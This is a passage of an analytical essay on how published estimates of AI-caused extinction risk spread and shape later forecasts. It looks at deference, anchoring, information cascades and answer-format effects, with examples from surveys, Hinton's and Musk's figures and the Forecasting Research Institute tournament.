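Ord's one in ten over a century is about 0.105 percent a year. Hubinger's figure, if taken as exactly 10 percent over ten years, is about 1.05 percent a year, ten times as much. The 10 percent median from AI Impacts has no time limit, so it can't be converted to an annual rate. An economist who took "10 percent" from a headline without its time period could therefore get the annual risk wrong by a factor of ten.

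Ord's yearly figure for the risk from AI is almost the same as the 0.1 percent in the Stern Review, but Stern was choosing a discount rate for a study of climate change. Someone who came across both figures might well mistake the similarity for two separate inquiries reaching the same answer.

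## How a published figure becomes someone's own estimate

Suppose four colleagues all say that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a newspaper printed the same figure last week. Anna has no view of her own and is quoting the newspaper. Ben would have said 2 percent, but he trusts the newspaper's expert more than himself, so he defers and says 10. Chloe was anchored by the figure: she started from the 10 percent she had read and adjusted it too little, though she thinks she worked out her own answer. David reached 10 percent from the arguments before the newspaper printed it.

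Now suppose the newspaper prints a correction saying the expert's figure was 1 percent. Anna starts quoting 1 percent, and Ben lowers his estimate to 1 or 2 percent. Chloe and David stay at 10. Chloe can sincerely deny that the newspaper influenced her, and questioning her further won't settle the matter, because she doesn't know what she would have said without seeing the figure. Researchers can detect this kind of influence only in groups, by comparing people who saw a figure with similar people who did not.

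People often combine several of these. A researcher might work through the arguments, notice that their estimate is far above their colleagues', lower it partway, and settle on a round number that feels familiar.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

Ben's 2 percent is his independent impression, and his 10 percent is his all-things-considered estimate. In *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as roughly what you would believe if you ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. An all-things-considered estimate takes both into account.

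An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a belief. For example, a reader who works through Carlsmith's six steps, chooses a probability for each and gets 8 percent has an independent impression, even though every step came from Carlsmith. Someone who moves their estimate towards Carlsmith's after learning only that his answer is above 10 percent is deferring to him.

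According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Independent impression*, the distinction between a person's opinion before and after they factor in everyone else's began with a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for the first kind of opinion. Hal Finney then wrote a post on the subject. Little followed until about 2017, when Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, published several posts that applied the distinction. Around the same time, according to the entry, Gregory Lewis separately arrived at the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Philosophers have a similar idea. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who accepts that the experts are probably right but to whom their own original conclusion still seems correct, and argues that these leftover inclinations can make a group of inquirers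 more accurate.

Someone who can consult only one person before making a decision should ask for that person's all-things-considered estimate, because it draws on the most information. When many people's estimates will be combined, it is better to ask for independent impressions. Combining already takes everyone's opinion into account, so if people have adjusted their answers toward others' views beforehand, some opinions are counted more than once.

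Aird tries to keep track of both his independent impression and his all-things-considered belief, to say which one he is reporting, and to feel comfortable reporting an independent impression even when better-informed people disagree. For example, his independent impression is that a permanent dystopia is plausibly more likely than extinction. Few people who have thought hard about existential risk seem to agree, so his all-things-considered belief is closer to what most of them believe, and he acts on that belief. But if he never mentioned his independent impression, the community's beliefs might become too uniform and too confident.

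People who replied to Aird doubted that anyone can keep independent impressions and opinions taken on trust apart for long. One expected them to "bleed into each other", as opinions taken on trust gradually come to feel like one's own. This is a serious problem for p(doom) in particular, because someone who read "5 percent" years ago and has forgotten where may honestly report it as an independent impression.

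### Where "5 to 19 percent" came from

In 2018 Rhys, who was writing a book, posted *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* to ask the forum for help with estimating the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 or within 100 years. Rhys found it useful to give this figure when talking to people about the long-term future. Rhys had been answering "~10% or 5-19%" and adding that it would be nice to get the number below 1 percent. The post lists four sources for the estimate.

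The 19 percent comes from the oldest source, the informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference. Rhys describes this figure as the risks "taken together", but Sandberg and Bostrom asked about total extinction risk as a separate item. The medians for the individual risks add up to about 17.6 percent. That sum counts nuclear war twice, because it also falls under "all wars". The second source, the Stern Review, uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year. Rhys correctly calls this a modelling assumption, but still converts it into 9.5 percent per century and uses it.

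The third source is a Vox article about extraterrestrial life, Boeree's *Why haven't we found aliens yet?* (2018), which mentions near the end that humanity may be gambling with its future. In a copy reposted on The NewsTalkers, a discussion site, the article credits "various specialists in existential risk" with estimates of 5 to 19 percent for extinction by the end of the century. Rhys traced the 19 to the 2008 survey but was "not sure where the 5% comes from". It may be the same survey's median for AI, or the 5 percent from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Either would be an estimate for AI alone, while the 19 percent covers every cause. If both figures came from the 2008 survey, the "various specialists" were one group at the Oxford conference answering two different questions.

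According to Rhys, the last source, the report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, cites the survey and the Stern Review and otherwise says that a reasonable estimate is hard to make. So the four sources contain one informal survey, one modelling assumption and a 5 percent figure of unknown origin. Some of the sources were also connected through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran the survey and helped write the 2016 report. Boeree's article was about a paper by three of the institute's researchers, including Sandberg.

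The survey was also small for its influence. *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), which Aird posted under his forum name, cites a later review by Simon Beard and colleagues that puts the number of participants at 13. If all 13 answered the question about total risk, the famous 19 percent is one person's guess, the median of the 13 answers.

Rhys deferred openly, writing in the post that the estimate "is taken from these sources" and conceding that the best support for it was an informal survey. But people who heard "I say about 10 percent" in conversation would not have known that the figure was drawn from other sources. The post also doesn't explain how Rhys got from those sources to 10. The number is close to Stern's 9.5 and lies inside Boeree's range.

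The replies show that estimates seemed scarce at the time. Lewis, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, could think of no source that Rhys had missed. Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thought Stern had picked the highest rate that would not sound alarmist. Another reader was "thoroughly shocked" to learn that knowledgeable people put the risk so high, and concluded that everyone in the movement should work only on existential risk. This reader took the figures as what experts believed, even though Rhys had just described them as weak.

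Outside the forum, a Vice article cited the same two figures together, calling Stern's 9.5 percent "quite low" next to the 19 percent from "a 2008 survey of experts", though it noted that Stern only "stipulates" the rate.

MichaelA was willing to bet that most readers of his 2020 post had seen the Oxford survey's figures, and he believed they had played a part in his own career change. Both statements are guesses, and neither shows whether people deferred to the figures or anchored on them. He first assumed the survey was so popular because no other estimates existed. Then he found that Beard and colleagues had catalogued many others, most of which he had never seen anyone quote. He also predicted people would use Ord's numbers in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

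Aird's remedy was to begin the post with a blank spreadsheet, where readers can write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, and then show them a database of as many published estimates as possible, in the hope that anchors in different directions would partly cancel out. The spreadsheet can only help people who have not yet seen the famous figures, and he thought most of his readers already had. Showing many estimates helps only if they are spread around a sensible value, which they won't be if most of them are copies or come from people who were unusually worried to begin with.

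### Hinton's two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton is one of the few well-known people who have publicly given both their own estimate and one that accounts for other people's opinions. Both of his figures in Wikipedia's table come from a Q&A with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published online in June 2024. Hinton explained that he does not usually mention his own figure of more than 50 percent "because there are other people who think it's less". His 10 to 20 percent took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

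Hinton was deferring to a circle of colleagues rather than to a published figure. He didn't say whose opinions he had considered or how much weight he gave each. Some of those colleagues may have adjusted their own views to match what they thought others, including Hinton, believed.

Newspapers usually quote the lower range. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gave it in December as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. This fairly reports what Hinton believes on balance, but many readers will assume that a Nobel laureate reached the figure from his own knowledge of the technology. His estimate on that basis is at least two and a half times as high.

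The headline in The Guardian also suggests that Hinton had recently become more worried, although he had given the same range in the METR session six months earlier. Before that, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* had reported his figure as 10 percent within 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over 20 years becomes 14.6 percent over 30 years, which is near the middle of the later range. Hinton may well have grown more worried during 2024, but the longer period alone could explain the difference.

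### What Musk's agreement adds

Elon Musk endorsed Hinton's estimate a few months before the METR session. TechRadar quotes him as saying "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" about the chance that AI would end humanity, at the Abundance Summit in March 2024. He put that chance at 10 or 20 percent. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) mistakenly reported that Hinton agreed with Musk.

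A year later, Hinton told CBS that he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called the figure a "wild guess" and said experts could agree only that the probability was very likely above 1 percent and below 99. Each man has cited the other for the same range, so a reader who saw only one of the interviews could easily mistake the figure for an independent estimate.

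Whether it is one depends on what Musk would have said if the danger had been different. The strength of his agreement as evidence is a ratio:

strength = P(Musk agrees, if the risk is high) / P(Musk agrees, if the risk is low)

If Musk would have repeated Hinton's number with a probability of 90 percent in either case, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. If he had studied the question himself and would have agreed with a probability of 60 percent when the risk was high and 30 percent when it was low, the ratio is 2, and the agreement should double the odds that a listener gives to the risk being high. (These percentages are invented.)

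Musk's wording suggests a ratio close to 1. He said he "probably" agreed with a named person, and gave no reasoning that would lead to 10 or 20 percent. But the ratio need not be exactly 1, since Musk runs an AI company and could have objected if the figure had seemed absurd. His agreement is some evidence that a well-informed person doesn't find the range ridiculous, but very little evidence for 15 percent over, say, 5 or 40.

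Hinton's figure, which Musk agreed with, may already have been an average. If Hinton's earlier public statements took other people's views into account in the way he described in June, Musk was endorsing the rough opinion of Hinton's acquaintances. Wikipedia's table lists Hinton and Musk separately, so anyone who averages its figures would count that opinion at least twice.

### Information cascades

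Aird's main reason for reporting independent impressions is to avoid information cascades, in which people follow earlier public judgments, so their own judgments no longer reveal their private information. Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the theory in separate papers in 1992. An information cascade can form even when everyone reasons well, unlike an availability cascade, which works through mere repetition.

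A game with two urns shows how it works. Urn A holds two red balls and one blue ball, and urn B holds two blue and one red. An experimenter secretly picks an urn. The players take turns drawing a ball from it, looking at the ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think the experimenter picked. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own ball.

1. The first player draws red and says A.
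2. The second also draws red and says A.
3. The third draws blue. But the earlier answers reveal two red balls, which outweigh one blue, so the sensible answer is still A.
4. The fourth player knows that the third would have said A with either colour, and so learns nothing from that answer. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and the sensible answer is again A.

Everyone after that says A too. A hundred players may agree, but their answers contain the information from only two balls.

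The cascade can also settle on the wrong urn. Each ball points to the right urn with probability 2/3, so two players in a row draw accurate balls with probability 4/9 and misleading ones with probability 1/9. Otherwise the two balls cancel out and the game is back where it started. The chance that everyone ends up wrong is therefore:

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If a hundred players simply showed each other their balls, the majority colour would mislead them less than one time in a thousand.

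Estimates of p(doom) should be less prone to this than guesses about urns, because a probability can carry more information than a choice between two answers. If speakers announced exact probabilities, and everyone knew how they had combined their own view with what they had heard, listeners could work out each speaker's private view. In practice, few speakers explain how they combined the two, and many round to 5, 10 or 20 percent.

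So far, people only suspect that a cascade has happened with AI forecasts. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that only a small fraction of the people who give dates for advanced AI have formed independent impressions. If so, people may be treating dates that all trace back to the same ten or so people as separate opinions. Clarke's suspicion is an impression from conversations, and it concerns dates rather than probabilities of catastrophe. The 2018 forum thread is at least a small documented example of the same pattern.

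### Double counting

Even without a cascade, adjusted estimates cause trouble when someone pools them as if they were independent. Suppose every member of a group gives a published figure the weight w and their own view the remaining weight, 1 − w. Then:

average of the stated estimates = (1 − w) × average of the private views + w × published figure

The size of the group does not appear in this formula. If w is one half, the published figure counts for as much as all the private views combined, whether there are ten people or ten thousand. A larger survey would look more reliable without reducing the published figure's influence.

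Beard described another kind of double counting in the 2018 thread, involving causes instead of people. A pandemic might lead to the collapse of a nuclear-armed state and then to a nuclear war. One researcher may count that disaster under pandemics and another under nuclear war, so someone who adds their estimates counts it twice. The total could also omit the disaster if each researcher leaves it for the other to count.

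### Three people and a published 5 percent

People usually hear estimates one after another, so each speaker can influence the next. Suppose Priya privately puts the risk at 50 percent, Tom at 5 percent and Ines at 1 percent. All three have read a published figure of 5 percent. They speak in the order listed, and each announces the average of their own view and the latest public figure.

They average in log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 50 percent is odds of 1, 5 percent is 1/19 and 1 percent is 1/99. Log-odds are the logarithms of these. An ordinary average of 50 and 1 percent is 25.5 percent, and it would hardly change if the 1 became 0.01, even though that is a hundred times smaller. The log-odds average falls from 9.1 to 1.0 percent, so it takes low estimates as seriously as high ones. Averaging two log-odds is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square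 root:

announced odds = √(own odds × latest public odds)

For Priya this gives odds of √(1 × 1/19), or about 0.229, which is a probability of 18.7 percent. Tom then averages his 5 percent with Priya's 18.7, and Ines averages her 1 percent with Tom's answer.

| Speaker | Private view | Latest public figure | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 50% | 5% | 18.7% |
| Tom | 5% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Ines | 1% | 9.9% | 3.2% |

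The highest private estimate is 50 times the lowest, but the range narrows to a factor of about 6 when the three give their estimates in public. They appear to be approaching a consensus, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Tom's original estimate matched the published figure exactly, but he doubled it because he happened to speak after Priya.

The average changes much less than the spread. Pooling the three private views in log-odds gives 7.5 percent, and pooling the announcements gives 8.6 percent. The announcements still give a listener a roughly accurate central estimate here, but anyone who took their narrower spread as a sign of certainty would be badly misled.

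The order of speaking also matters. If Ines goes first and Priya last, the three announce 2.3, 3.4 and 15.7 percent, which pool to 5.0 percent instead of 8.6. The published figure has the most influence on whoever speaks first. In the original order, a published figure of 10 percent would have led Priya to announce 25 percent, but Ines would only have gone from 3.2 to 3.5. Over all three announcements, the published figure still gets 29 percent of the weight in the pooled average, as much as Priya's own view and more than Tom's (25 percent) or Ines's (17 percent).

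These numbers assume equal weights, and someone who trusted the published figure less would move less. Speakers can have good reason to move. Tom may think Priya knows something he doesn't, for example, though moving towards her estimate makes his announcement less useful to anyone who has already heard hers.

A listener who knew the order and the rule could undo the averaging:

own log-odds = 2 × announced log-odds − latest public log-odds

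A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how far Hinton deferred to others. If his own estimate was exactly 50 percent and he gave other people's opinions the same weight as his own, his 10 to 20 percent implies that those opinions averaged between about 1 and 6 percent. The equal weighting is a guess, and the calculation is possible only because he gave both numbers. Most speakers give only one, so a listener who hears 19, 10 and 3 percent can't tell whether the speakers are Priya, Tom and Ines or three people who reached those numbers independently.

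## Whether forecasters shown earlier figures moved towards them

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament received background material on the questions, including earlier estimates where these existed, before giving their own. The AI experts among them gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One critic thought this was suspiciously close to the estimates they had read.

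### The tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions). Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks to humanity in general. Everyone forecast alone in the first of four stages. Later they worked in teams, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, argue in writing and revise their answers.

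Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes in a post on the tournament's AI results. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. They could also win prizes for well-argued written reasons. The scoring gave people a motive to find out what others believed, and published estimates are an obvious place to look. But participants did not have to agree with the others, and could predict that the experts would say 5 percent while giving 0.1 percent as their own forecast.

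The AI questions covered two events. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The medians were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
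| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction through AI by 2100, the AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, misquoted these figures in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said he thought AI experts had put extinction through AI at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. Those are the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes combined, which he had given correctly earlier in the interview.

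### The case for anchoring

The critic made the argument in a comment under Hadshar's post. According to the comment, the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Participants saw these figures before they settled on a forecast.
2. The figures cluster, since four of the seven are exactly 5 percent.
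3. Members of the public give wildly different answers when the wording and examples in a question change, so experts are probably open to similar influence.
4. The AI experts' median came out close to the cluster.
5. The experts were therefore probably reluctant, without knowing it, to stray far from 5 percent.

The critic presented this as one of several possible causes, and thought the way the institute found its experts might also have raised their estimates.

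One participant, who had put the chance of extinction through AI at 22 percent, suspected that many others took Ord's 10 percent and Carlsmith's similar figure as the "doomer" opinion and "didn't want to go above it and be even crazier". Another recalled some deference to published estimates and group averages, and remembered people, perhaps an eighth of the group, imitating Carlsmith's forecast with their own numbers. A participant who had joined as a biology expert wrote in an online comment that they had little to contribute on AI, so they "just went with what everyone else was predicting".

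These accounts describe different kinds of behaviour. The biology expert knowingly deferred to others. The people who imitated Carlsmith borrowed his way of breaking up the problem, but they could still have formed an independent impression. Only the participant at 22 percent described anchoring, and that participant was guessing about other people's thinking.

### Did the experts land on 5 percent?

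The participant who estimated 22 percent confirms that the question material mentioned Ord and Carlsmith, so forecasters could read at least part of the list. It is less clear how many did. One participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another described forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. People that careless may have skipped the background material, but if they glanced at it, they would have been the most likely to borrow a number.

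Four of the estimates on the list are 5 percent, but the full list ranges from 0.05 to 10 percent, a factor of 200, so a participant who wanted a published precedent for a very low estimate could find one.

The weakest part of the argument is the match between the list and the result. The experts' median was 3 percent, not 5, and the critic could have chosen several other numbers. The same group gave medians of 12 percent for a catastrophe by 2100 and 1.1 percent for extinction by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, a smaller group of 23 domain experts gave a median of 6 percent for extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. With this many medians, one was likely to fall near 5 or 10 percent whatever the experts had read.

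The tournament forecasts could also resemble the earlier survey figures without having been influenced by them. A participant who replied to the critic guessed that the tournament and the surveys had included similar people, who therefore started out with similar opinions.

### The superforecasters and the same list

The superforecasters had the same background material and gave 0.38 percent, less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list. This looks like good evidence against anchoring. If seeing 5 percent four times in a list of seven estimates can keep AI specialists near that figure, we might expect it to influence people who know less about AI at least as much.

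The critic answered that superforecasters are better at resisting such biases, and that they noticed how many of the estimates came from one community. That may be true, but almost any result would fit an argument that counts a group near 5 percent as anchored and a group far from it as good at resisting anchors.

The superforecasters' low answer does not clear the list, either, because 0.38 percent could be far above what they would have said without it. Suppose that every participant averaged their own view with 5 percent in log-odds, giving each the same weight. Working backwards from the medians gives:

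| Group | Median given | Own median, if 5% had no influence | Own median, if 5% had half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 3% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.03% |

In the last column, the list raised the experts' median 1.7-fold and the superforecasters' about 14-fold. The superforecasters, who ended up furthest from the published figure, would have moved the most. The medians don't show which column is closer to the truth.

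If the critic is right that skilled forecasters resist anchors better and that the list pulled estimates upwards, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates of long-run risk than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' long-range answers with their accuracy on the 38 questions that now have known outcomes, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. On average, they had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while the experts had given 24.6 percent. These findings count somewhat against the idea that the superforecasters gave low estimates because they were more skilled. The evidence is indirect and weak, because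 people who are good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may not be better at resisting anchors.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, allow another check. The participants with the best scores presumably paid the most attention to what others thought. If that attention had drawn them towards the published figures, their estimates should be closer to 5 percent than everyone else's, but they were further away. Hadshar reports a median of 0.088 percent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent for the top fifth of domain experts. However, the expert figure comes from five people, and someone who predicts others well may be unusually good at keeping those predictions separate from their own view.

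### A ceiling at 10 percent

The participant at 22 percent suggested that Ord and Carlsmith had set the highest estimate that seemed respectable, and that people who privately thought the risk was higher didn't publish figures above it. This kind of anchoring would make worried people's published estimates too low, whereas the critic suspected that the experts' median was too high.

A ceiling would have had little effect on that median. If five of the 29 experts believed the probability was 20 or 30 percent but reported 10, they would still have been in the upper half, and only the mean would have fallen. The suspicion may be correct, but it would not explain the median, which is the figure people quote.

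There is also some evidence that the most worried participants did not understate their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts and overestimated how high other people's would be. People who expect others to be nearly as worried as they are have less reason to fear looking crazy. A proper test would check whether answers cluster at 10 percent and are scarce just above it, and whether this pattern is stronger than at other round numbers, since people favour round numbers anyway.

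### Borrowing Carlsmith's steps

Someone who copies Carlsmith's six steps can end up near his figure without being influenced by the figure itself. The participant who reported the copying suspected that long chains of probabilities lead to about 5 percent almost by default, because people can't properly imagine each step and so choose something not far from 50 percent. The arithmetic fits this reasonably well, since six steps at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, and six at 56 percent give 3 percent, the experts' median. To reach 22 percent, a forecaster would have to average about 78 percent per step.

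The individual steps may act as anchors too. The first four of Carlsmith's six probabilities were 65, 80, 40 and 65 percent. A reader who thinks him a little too gloomy might cut each of the six by a tenth, so that 65 becomes 58.5. These cuts seem modest, but they would lower the overall estimate from 5 percent to 2.7 percent. The reader would feel, with some justification, that they had thought about every step, although their estimate would still come mostly from Carlsmith's figures.

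If only an eighth of participants did this, it cannot have changed a median much. But that figure is one person's recollection of one group, and nobody knows whether the AI experts did it more often than other participants.

### Four months of other people's numbers

Besides the background list, participants could see their teammates' forecasts for most of the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute had offered them money to persuade one another. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues likewise found that neither side materially moved the other.

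The forecasts changed little, although the experts had months to move down towards 0.38 percent and the superforecasters had months to move up towards 3 percent. This counts against the view that seeing a number is enough to shift a forecaster. But it reveals little about the effect of the list of published figures, which came with the questions. The list could have had its full effect before anyone entered a first forecast, and that effect could then have persisted. The first-stage forecasts were independent of other participants' views but not of the published figures.

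Participants gave some practical reasons for the lack of movement. One found that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He could not get sceptical colleagues to look closely enough at recent progress in AI to see why he disagreed. Many participants also dropped out before the end (19 percent of superforecasters and 51 percent of experts).

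Karger and colleagues argue that participants who weighed evidence methodically should have learned something from each other, whereas people seeking to confirm their existing beliefs would behave much as these participants did, especially on distant questions where they face no prospect of an embarrassing result. According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-generated comparison of the paper's draft and published versions, the paper also suggests that people held on to positions they had taken in public. If so, a forecaster's main anchor was their own first answer. The comparison also quotes outside evaluators of the draft, who asked whether displaying "Prior Forecasts" could have caused substantial anchoring. According to the comparison, the published version partly addresses this concern by acknowledging that past public commitments can anchor people. However, attachment to one's own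 earlier answer is a different influence from a displayed forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and much more discussion in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks, the median participant who was sceptical about AI risk spent 80 hours on the question, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group came down, but by only 8 percent in log-odds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two sides largely understood each other's arguments, so poor communication is no longer a good explanation for their disagreement.

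All of these people had opinions to defend. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, made the same point about the tournament's experts, saying that most already held considered views, so the way the institute asked the questions was less likely to affect their answers. This is plausible, but it applies only to influence during the tournament. An expert who had settled on 3 percent by 2021 might already have been influenced by reading Ord. The critic replied that people in the effective altruism community might already have a p(doom), but that most others would not, and that expertise in AI does not make anyone immune to anchoring.

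### An audience at Harvard

People without settled views are easier to find at a public lecture than in a forecasting tournament. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that an audience at Harvard answered twice on the evening of 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

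About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from the range of 40 to 60 percent to the range of 60 to 80, which the study reports as a change from 50 to 70. That makes the effect look about three times as large as the mean does. With only seven ranges to choose from, a median can either stay where it is or jump by a whole range, and here a modest shift was enough to carry it over the boundary. Most people did not change their answer at all: 54 chose the same range twice, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. (Some of the 54 may have changed their minds a little, since a person could go from 41 to 59 percent without leaving the range.)

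The changes were very uneven:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the rest. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The result for self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance, but the pattern in the other rows fits the tournament, where people who knew the subject mostly kept their estimates.

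The study had no control group, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the event. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time because they had spent an hour thinking about the end of the world, or because they felt that the speaker expected it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. A simple remedy would have been to survey a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterwards, then compare the two. No one's first answer could then have influenced their second.

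Even with good controls, the survey would have measured the effect of a whole evening's argument. The audience heard reasons, objections and a speaker with obvious conviction, along with a book title that implies a probability close to 100 percent. Newcomers may have changed their estimates because they learned something, because they deferred to Soares, or because the title anchored them, and the survey results can't show which.

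### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of a published figure, an experimenter has to vary only that figure. Participants would read identical background material, except that a random half would see one published estimate and the other half a different one. The institute gave everyone in the tournament the same material, so there is no second group to compare with. Comparing the experts with the superforecasters can't isolate the effect either, because both groups could read the same figures.

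Psychologists summarise such experiments with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median with the high figure − median with the low figure) / (high figure − low figure)

An index of 0 means the figure made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the figures did. Suppose that in an invented trial, people shown 1 percent give a median answer of 3 percent, and people shown 20 percent give a median of 8 percent. The index is (8 − 3) / (20 − 1), or about 0.26, so each extra percentage point in the published figure raised the median answer by about a quarter of a point.

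The name is slightly misleading, because some of that quarter may be perfectly reasonable. If the experimenter says that an expert gave the figure, a reader who knows little about AI ought to take it into account. To separate anchoring from deference, the trial would need two further groups who watch the experimenter draw 1 or 20 percent at random, so that the figure carries no information. If their medians were 4 and 6 percent, their index would be 2/19, or about 0.11. Roughly 0.11 of the original 0.26 would then be anchoring, and the remaining 0.15 or so would come from trust in the expert. (This assumes that the two influences simply add up.)

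A group that sees no figure would also be useful, because it would show how far each figure moved the answers, which the index alone does not. If that group's median were 5 percent, the low figure would have lowered answers by 2 points and the high one would have raised them by 3. This group matters most for the argument about the tournament, because the critic's claim is about what the AI experts would have said without the list.

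Small probabilities make the index sensitive to the choice of scale. For the invented trial it is 0.32 in log-odds instead of 0.26, and the two values would differ more for figures as far apart as 0.05 and 10 percent. Medians are also unreliable when most people answer with round numbers. The median might stay at 5 percent despite a real shift, or move to 10 percent because of a trivial one, as may have happened with the Harvard audience's ranges. The experimenter would do better to compare the full distributions of answers.

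Finding suitable participants could be the hardest part. Someone who already knows that "AI researchers say 5 percent" has seen a published figure, even if assigned to the group that is supposed to see none. Aird expected this of most of his readers in 2020, and the headline figures have spread much further since. The experiment would work best on people who have heard little about AI risk, but such people moved most at Harvard, so an index measured on them would probably overstate the effect on specialists.

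## How the answer format shapes the number given

Two people who have never seen a headline figure can still give the same p(doom) because both have to fit a vague belief into the same answer format. A researcher can ask for a percentage, the X in "1 in X", or a choice among ranges, and each format makes some numbers feel normal and others strange.

Economists have measured the effect of answer format in surveys about inflation, where people divide their probability among a set of ranges. Shifting the ranges moved the average forecast from −0.32 percent to 8.15 percent. Doubling the width of the ranges made people appear about twice as uncertain, because they spread their probability over roughly five ranges whatever the width. People experience inflation when they shop, but few have any feel for the chance of human extinction, so the format has more room to influence their estimates of it.

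### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from surveys of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Most were from the UK and the US, according to a post that Williams wrote with the institute. The median was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both fall between the superforecasters' medians (1 and 0.38 percent) and the experts' (6 and 3 percent). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

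The institute then asked the same group a different version of the question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

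Since 5 percent is 1 in 20 and 2 percent is 1 in 50, the estimates had fallen by these factors:

any cause: 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

AI: 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

With a world population of 8 billion, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

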